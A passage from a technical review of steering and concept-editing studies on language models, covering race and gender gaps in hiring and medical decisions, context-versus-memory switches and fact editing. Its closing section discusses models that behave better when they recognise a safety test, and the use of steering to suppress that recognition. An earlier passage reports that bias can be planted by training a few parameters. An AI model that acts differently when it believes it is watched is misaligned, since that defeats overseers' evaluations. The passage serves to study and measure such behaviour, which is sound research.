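The table shows the results with the Meta prompt, averaged over four anti-discrimination instructions. Positive gaps favour Black applicants.

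| Model | Interview rate before and after | Race gap before | Race gap after | Expected gap if only the overall rate had changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 79.6%, 79.3% | 2.1 points | −0.5 | 2.2 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 53.5%, 67.0% | 10.3 points | 0.2 | 9.2 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 83.1%, 86.7% | 3.8 points | 0.5 | 3.2 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 39.7%, 32.9% | 11.6 points | −0.6 | 10.7 |

The last column checks for floor and ceiling effects. It shows what each model's race gap in interview rates would be if only the overall rate had changed and the gap in log-odds had stayed the same. These gaps would have shrunk a little at most, so the edit did reduce the dependence on race.

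A ceiling effect explains part of the difference between the short and realistic prompts. With the short prompt, the models accepted 86% to 95% of applicants, which left little room for a gap. Mistral's race gap grew from 2.0 percentage points with the short prompt to 11.6 with the realistic one. At the short prompt's acceptance rate, the same log-odds difference that produced the 11.6-point gap would have produced a gap of only about 5.5 points. The realistic prompt still increased Mistral's dependence on race, from 0.17 to 0.49 in log-odds.

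The intervention removed gender gaps less completely. Mistral's gap in favour of women fell from 6.8 points to 2.4. In Gemma-3 12B, the gap under one of the four instructions rose from 3.6 points to 5.4, though this could be chance because there were so few résumés.

The edit must have changed more than the effect of race on Gemma-3 12B's interview decisions, although Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in interview rates mainly to the correction of bias. Before the edit, the model accepted 48% of White applicants and 59% of Black applicants. Afterwards it accepted 67% of both, which is higher than either group's original rate. In a second realistic setting, where the prompt named General Motors and asked for roughly the top 10% of professionals, the edit raised the model's average acceptance rate from 59% to 74%.

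### Whether qualifications still count

An edit can close a race gap by making the model ignore the résumé. In the invented example below, all three versions accept 55% of applicants overall.

| Version | Strong résumé, Black / White | Weak résumé, Black / White | Race gap | Effect of a strong résumé |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 80% / 70% | 40% / 30% | 10 points | 40 points |
| Edited, still selective | 75% / 75% | 35% / 35% | 0 | 40 points |
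| Edited, no longer selective | 55% / 55% | 55% / 55% | 0 | 0 |

The race gap and the overall rate are the same in both edited versions, so an evaluator who reported only those two numbers could not distinguish the versions. Karvonen and Marks did not report how interview decisions responded to qualifications. They found that scores on MMLU, the general knowledge test, fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. This is some evidence against general damage, but a model can answer MMLU questions correctly and still evaluate résumés badly.

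The missing test is whether qualifications still affect the model's decisions after the intervention, which requires résumés that differ in known ways. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) built 210 such résumés by changing qualifications in a set of baseline résumés, then measured how a screening model's decisions responded across 14 job descriptions. Running the model on these résumés with and without the intervention would show whether the effect of each qualification remained. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) also measures both bias and the validity of the model's choices.

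A claim that an intervention increased bias can also be compared with the change in how much weight the model gives to qualifications. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) compared ten models before and after post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and human preferences. The advantage for female candidates became 5.0 times as large, the advantage for Black candidates 5.1 times and the penalty for disabled candidates 2.5 times, but the weight on each qualification also became between 3.4 and 4.5 times as large.

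Relative to the effect of qualifications, the two advantages grew by only about 10% to 50%, and the disability penalty shrank. Much of the change looks like the general stretch described earlier, since the models barely responded to anything in the profiles before post-training. The absolute gaps still matter to applicants, but the cause affects how to fix them, because undoing a general stretch would also make the model less responsive to qualifications.

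Equal average rates can also hide unequal treatment of the same qualification. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) varied freelancers' attributes in every combination and found little average discrimination, but skills and experience counted differently for different demographic groups. If experience adds 30 percentage points to one group's acceptance rate and 10 to another's, the averages can match even though experienced members of the second group are accepted less often than equally experienced members of the first. Erasing group membership should remove this difference as well, and the experimenter can check by adding a three-way interaction term for the edit, the group and the qualification.

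*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found that adding an expertise vector noticeably changed hiring rates in every model it tested. It also found that Gemma models' decisions were sensitive to candidates' expertise, while Llama models relied on other attributes. The changed hiring rates could be a pure shift, in which the model treats every candidate as more expert, so they don't answer the question about qualifications either.

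### Closing a gap by rejecting everyone

*On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025) shows how a bias score can mislead when overall acceptance changes. Nguyen and Tan asked small Gemma and Llama models to decide on invented university and job applicants whose names suggested one of four races. For each set of qualifications, they took the standard deviation of the model's decisions (1 for yes, 0 for no) across the four races. The bias score is the average of these standard deviations, multiplied by 100. It is zero if race never changes a decision, including when the model rejects everyone.

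Researchers searched for a "race subspace", a set of directions in one layer along which swapping two applicants' activations has the same effect on the decision as swapping their names. For Gemma, this subspace had 500 of the layer's 2,048 dimensions. They then replaced each applicant's values in the subspace with the average over all races. The table shows the results for Gemma.

| Task and intervention | Bias score before and after | Change in acceptance rate |
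|---|---|---|
| Admissions, average the race subspace | 13.5, 5.8 | +5.0 points |
| Admissions, tell the model to disregard affirmative action | 13.5, 0.0 | −55.4 points |
| Admissions, remove a random subspace | 13.5, 0.0 | −55.4 points |
| Hiring, average the subspace found in admissions | 7.3, 2.7 | +4.3 points |
| Hiring, remove a random subspace | 7.3, 4.0 | +5.7 points |
| Admissions as a bulleted list, average the subspace found in prose | 9.5, 3.1 | −37.2 points |

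The two perfect scores come from a model that rejected every applicant. Telling Llama that it is "very important" to ignore race also reduced the score to zero in admissions, but because the model accepted every applicant.

The subspace found in admissions seemed to transfer to hiring, but removing a random subspace achieved almost half the score and more than two-thirds of the reduction that removing the admissions subspace did. The results are therefore modest evidence that the transfer involved race in particular.

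Changing the format from prose to a bulleted list caused a clearer failure. The bias score fell by two-thirds, but the acceptance rate fell from about 41% to 4%. The model now accepted 5.25% of Black applicants and 1.25% of Asian applicants. The largest gap between any two races rose from 0.29 to 1.48 in log-odds. By that measure, the decisions depended on race more than before.

Karvonen and Marks's edits transferred to new prompts better than Nguyen and Tan's. The directions came from synthetic prompts that mostly signalled race through names or stated it outright, but they also worked when the only clue was membership of a college's alumni network. Mistral's gap between applicants linked to historically Black colleges and those linked to mainly White ones fell from 7.6 points to about 1. Karvonen and Marks used larger models and edited every layer and token, whereas Nguyen and Tan edited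 one layer at the last token. Any of these differences could explain the better transfer.

### Changing a patient's gender or race inside the model

In medicine, researchers have used similar interventions to measure a dependence as well as remove it. Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, recorded a model's activation at "Male" in "The patient is Male", and another at "Female". They took 1,000 hospital summaries of patients with anxiety, removed words that revealed gender, and copied one of the two activations into the model as it assessed the risk of depression. This creates a minimal pair with identical text that differs only in the copied activation.

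OLMo-7B-Instruct judged patients to be at risk 3.5 percentage points more often with the female activation than with the male one. In a similar test for race, the difference between the Black and White activations was 8.25 points. These differences varied by 2.2 and 5.8 points respectively. The researchers doubled the copied activations to make them effective, so the differences may not match what the words would cause. However, stating the patient's gender or race in the prompt shifted the judgements in the same direction.

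Gender was also easier to change than race. Copying an activation, scaled up by a suitable amount, into a single middle layer changed the gender in every invented case history the model wrote. Changing race required edits to several layers, and even those did not always work. An edit to one layer is therefore more likely to miss part of the information about race.

In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) tried to remove the influence of race using sparse autoencoders, which represent a model's activations as a long list of features, most of them inactive at any time. One feature responded to mentions of Black patients, but also to words such as "cocaine" and "incarceration".

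Switching that feature off reduced the share of Black patients from 88% to 46% when a small Gemma model invented patients with cocaine abuse. An instruction to avoid stereotypes reduced it only to 64%. Switching the feature off had a much weaker effect when models judged the same case with only the patient's race changed. These cases were real patient notes, except in the pain treatment task, which used medical scenarios from a bias test.

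| Task | Difference in log-odds between Black and White versions, before | Reduction from switching off race features |
|---|---|---|
| Uterine fibroids | 0.51 | 0.05 |
| Gestational hypertension | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Cocaine abuse | 0.15 | None |
| Pain treatment, smaller model | 0.17 | None |
| Pain treatment, larger model | −0.20 | None |

Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race is more entangled with clinical concepts in realistic tasks. The two tests also differ in that the invented patients show how often the model writes a particular race, averaged over its output, while the notes and scenarios show how much a judgement depends on race. Switching off a feature can make the model write about fewer Black patients without changing how it treats a Black patient's notes.

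### Why erasing an attribute does not guarantee fairness

In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) reduced bias by making race more prominent. They asked Llama 3 models to pair the words "black" and "white" with words such as "revolver" and "wallet". Random pairing would link "black" with the negative word 50% of the time. The 70-billion-parameter model made that link 64.1% of the time before post-training and 91.4% afterwards. Yet post-training cut the model's agreement with openly stated stereotypes from 49.6% to 8.1%.

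They attribute this to the post-trained model treating "black" and "white" as colours when the context is ambiguous, so that it does not apply what it learned about avoiding racial bias. Using first names that suggest race, which are harder to mistake for colours, lowered the figure to 38.5%.

One experiment replaced the activations for "black" and "white" in a smaller Llama model with those for the same words in the phrase "Race: black and white". This reduced biased pairings from 97.3% to 71.2%. Fine-tuning the model to read the words as races lowered the rate to 42.4%, slightly below the unbiased 50%. Changes to early layers worked best. The steering results come from only 40 prompts for each kind of bias, and some fine-tuned versions left about 17% of questions on other bias tests unanswered, compared with 0.7% before fine-tuning. Even so, the steering result is evidence against the idea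 that less information about race always means less bias.

Erasing a model's representation of race could create a gap in acceptance where there was none. Suppose, as an invented example, that certain words in a profile lower the log-odds of acceptance by 1 through a stereotype, and that the model adds 1 back whenever it represents the applicant's race. The two effects cancel. Erasing the representation removes the correction but leaves the stereotype, so a gap of 1 in the log-odds appears.

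A model's decisions can therefore depend on race even after researchers erase its representation of race. This is consistent with the hiring results, because names signal race clearly, while the word-pairing task depends on an ambiguity.

*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) reports the reverse case, in which a model represents race but its decisions do not depend on it. They tested Gemma-3 12B on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name suggested a Black or White applicant. Their regression let the effect of race differ at each level of credit score, so opposite gaps could not cancel out. They found no gap in approvals, although the difference between the two groups' activations grew through most of the model's layers.

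They then added 5 to 40 times the average difference between the groups' activations, which reversed nearly all decisions at some layers. Steering had a strong effect in one direction, such as when it moved White applicants' activations towards the Black average, and a much weaker effect in the other. They interpret this asymmetry as hidden bias, but any vector that lowers the log-odds of approval will turn approvals into denials when added and make approvals more secure when subtracted. Qwen2.5 also showed the opposite asymmetry.

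Swapping the names, a change of natural size, had made no difference to approvals. The steering results therefore show that someone could make the decisions depend on race, not that they already do. That is still a security problem, since Tripathy and Buckmann also introduced consistent bias by training fewer than 6,000 parameters in a single layer.

### Switching between the prompt and stored knowledge

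The clearest example of a dependence that researchers can turn on and off comes from Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*. A model that reads "The capital of France is London" and then has to name the capital of France can answer from the prompt (London) or from what it learned in training (Paris). Minder and colleagues looked for a direction that controls this choice:

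1. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on prompts that contained a false statement, a question and an instruction either to follow the statement or to ignore it.
2. They ran pairs of prompts that differed only in the instruction and copied the outputs of attention layers from one to the other. Copying layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer.
3. They learned a single direction **u** in layer 16. Replacing one prompt's position along **u** with the position from its partner had to produce the partner's answer, while the model's weights stayed fixed.
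4. They deleted the instruction from the prompt and set the position along **u** themselves, to 6 for following the prompt and −6 for using stored knowledge.

The last step uses the same operation as affine concept editing, which removes a difference between prompts by using a single neutral value. Here there are two values, so the experimenter can choose between behaviours.

Minder and colleagues scored a pair as correct only if, for the same statement and question, the model gave the prompt's answer at one steering setting and its stored answer at the other. A model that always copied from the prompt would be right half the time but would score zero on pairs. The fine-tuned model got 83% of pairs right with steering, compared with 95% with the written instruction. Steering along the same direction got 73% right in the version of Llama without the extra fine-tuning, well above that model's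 score with written instructions. It failed completely in the base model when the prompt had no worked examples, probably because that model had not learned to follow instructions. Gemma-2 9B and Mistral 7B had similar directions.

Tests with conflicting sources are useful because they can produce a crossover interaction, which no change of scale can remove. The next example uses invented figures for how often a model answers "London" when choosing between London and Paris.

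| Setting | Asked for France's capital; prompt says London | Asked for England's capital; prompt says Paris |
|---|---|---|
| Use stored knowledge | 10% | 90% |
| Follow the prompt | 90% | 10% |

Moving the setting towards the prompt raises the rate of "London" for one question and lowers it for the other. A vector that only made the word "London" more likely would raise the rate for both.

The switch worked better when the model could copy the answer directly than when it had to use the prompt's statement in a further calculation, such as working out (5 + 1)/2 given "5 = 9". Results at the two extreme settings do not show what happens between them, where the model might give both sources some weight or flip abruptly from one to the other.

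### Editing a fact and what follows from it

A weight edit can make a model answer that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome without changing the model's other conclusions that depend on where the tower is.

| Question after the edit | Correct answer | What a wrong answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Which city is the Eiffel Tower in? | Rome | The edit failed |
| Which country is it in? | Italy | The model does not use the new fact to reach this conclusion |
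| Which city is the Louvre in? | Paris | The edit affected other facts |
| Who designed the Eiffel Tower? | The same as before | The edit damaged other knowledge about the tower |

If the edited model says the tower is in Rome but then says its country is France, its answer about the country still depends on the old location. The edit may have only made the word "Rome" likely after a question about where the tower is.

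*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested whether edited models update conclusions that depend on a chain of facts. An edit that changes who the British prime minister is, for instance, should also change the answer to "Who is married to the British prime minister?" The edited models recalled the new facts well but did very badly on the chained questions. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) used about 5,000 edits to test both the facts that should change as a result and the facts that should stay the same. The editing methods often failed to produce consistent changes, and stating the new fact in the prompt gave the best scores.

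An edited model may fail a chained question because the edit did not reach the relevant computation or because the model cannot answer such questions at all. Testing the unedited model with the new fact stated in the prompt helps separate these explanations. If it reaches the right conclusion, the problem is probably the edit.

Editing the same fact in several ways gives stronger evidence, much as Shih and colleagues followed one edit with different moves. If the tower's new location is Rome, Berlin or Madrid, the country should become Italy, Germany or Spain. An edit that just happened to make "Italy" more likely would pass only the Rome test.

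### Steering a model's recognition of tests

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better during it than it would in ordinary use. Researchers have tried to suppress this recognition by steering. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of scenarios that contain signs of a test and 10% of matched scenarios that do not. If steering changes the rates to 10% and 10%, it has removed the dependence on those signs. If the rates become 10% and 18%, steering has raised both by 8 points and left the difference between them unchanged. Measuring only the scenarios with signs of a test would not distinguish these outcomes, because the rate there is 10% in both.

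The system card Anthropic released with Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) describes suppressing internal representations related to test recognition and then measuring misbehaviour in test scenarios. This measures average behaviour within tests.

Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, measured how a model responded to a cue that it was being tested. They trained the model to add type hints (labels that state what kind of data a piece of code expects) more often when it appeared to be under evaluation. Steering then made the model act as if it were in ordinary use, even when the cue was present. They built the steering vector from the model before this training, so the vector could not have come from the learned link between tests and type hints.
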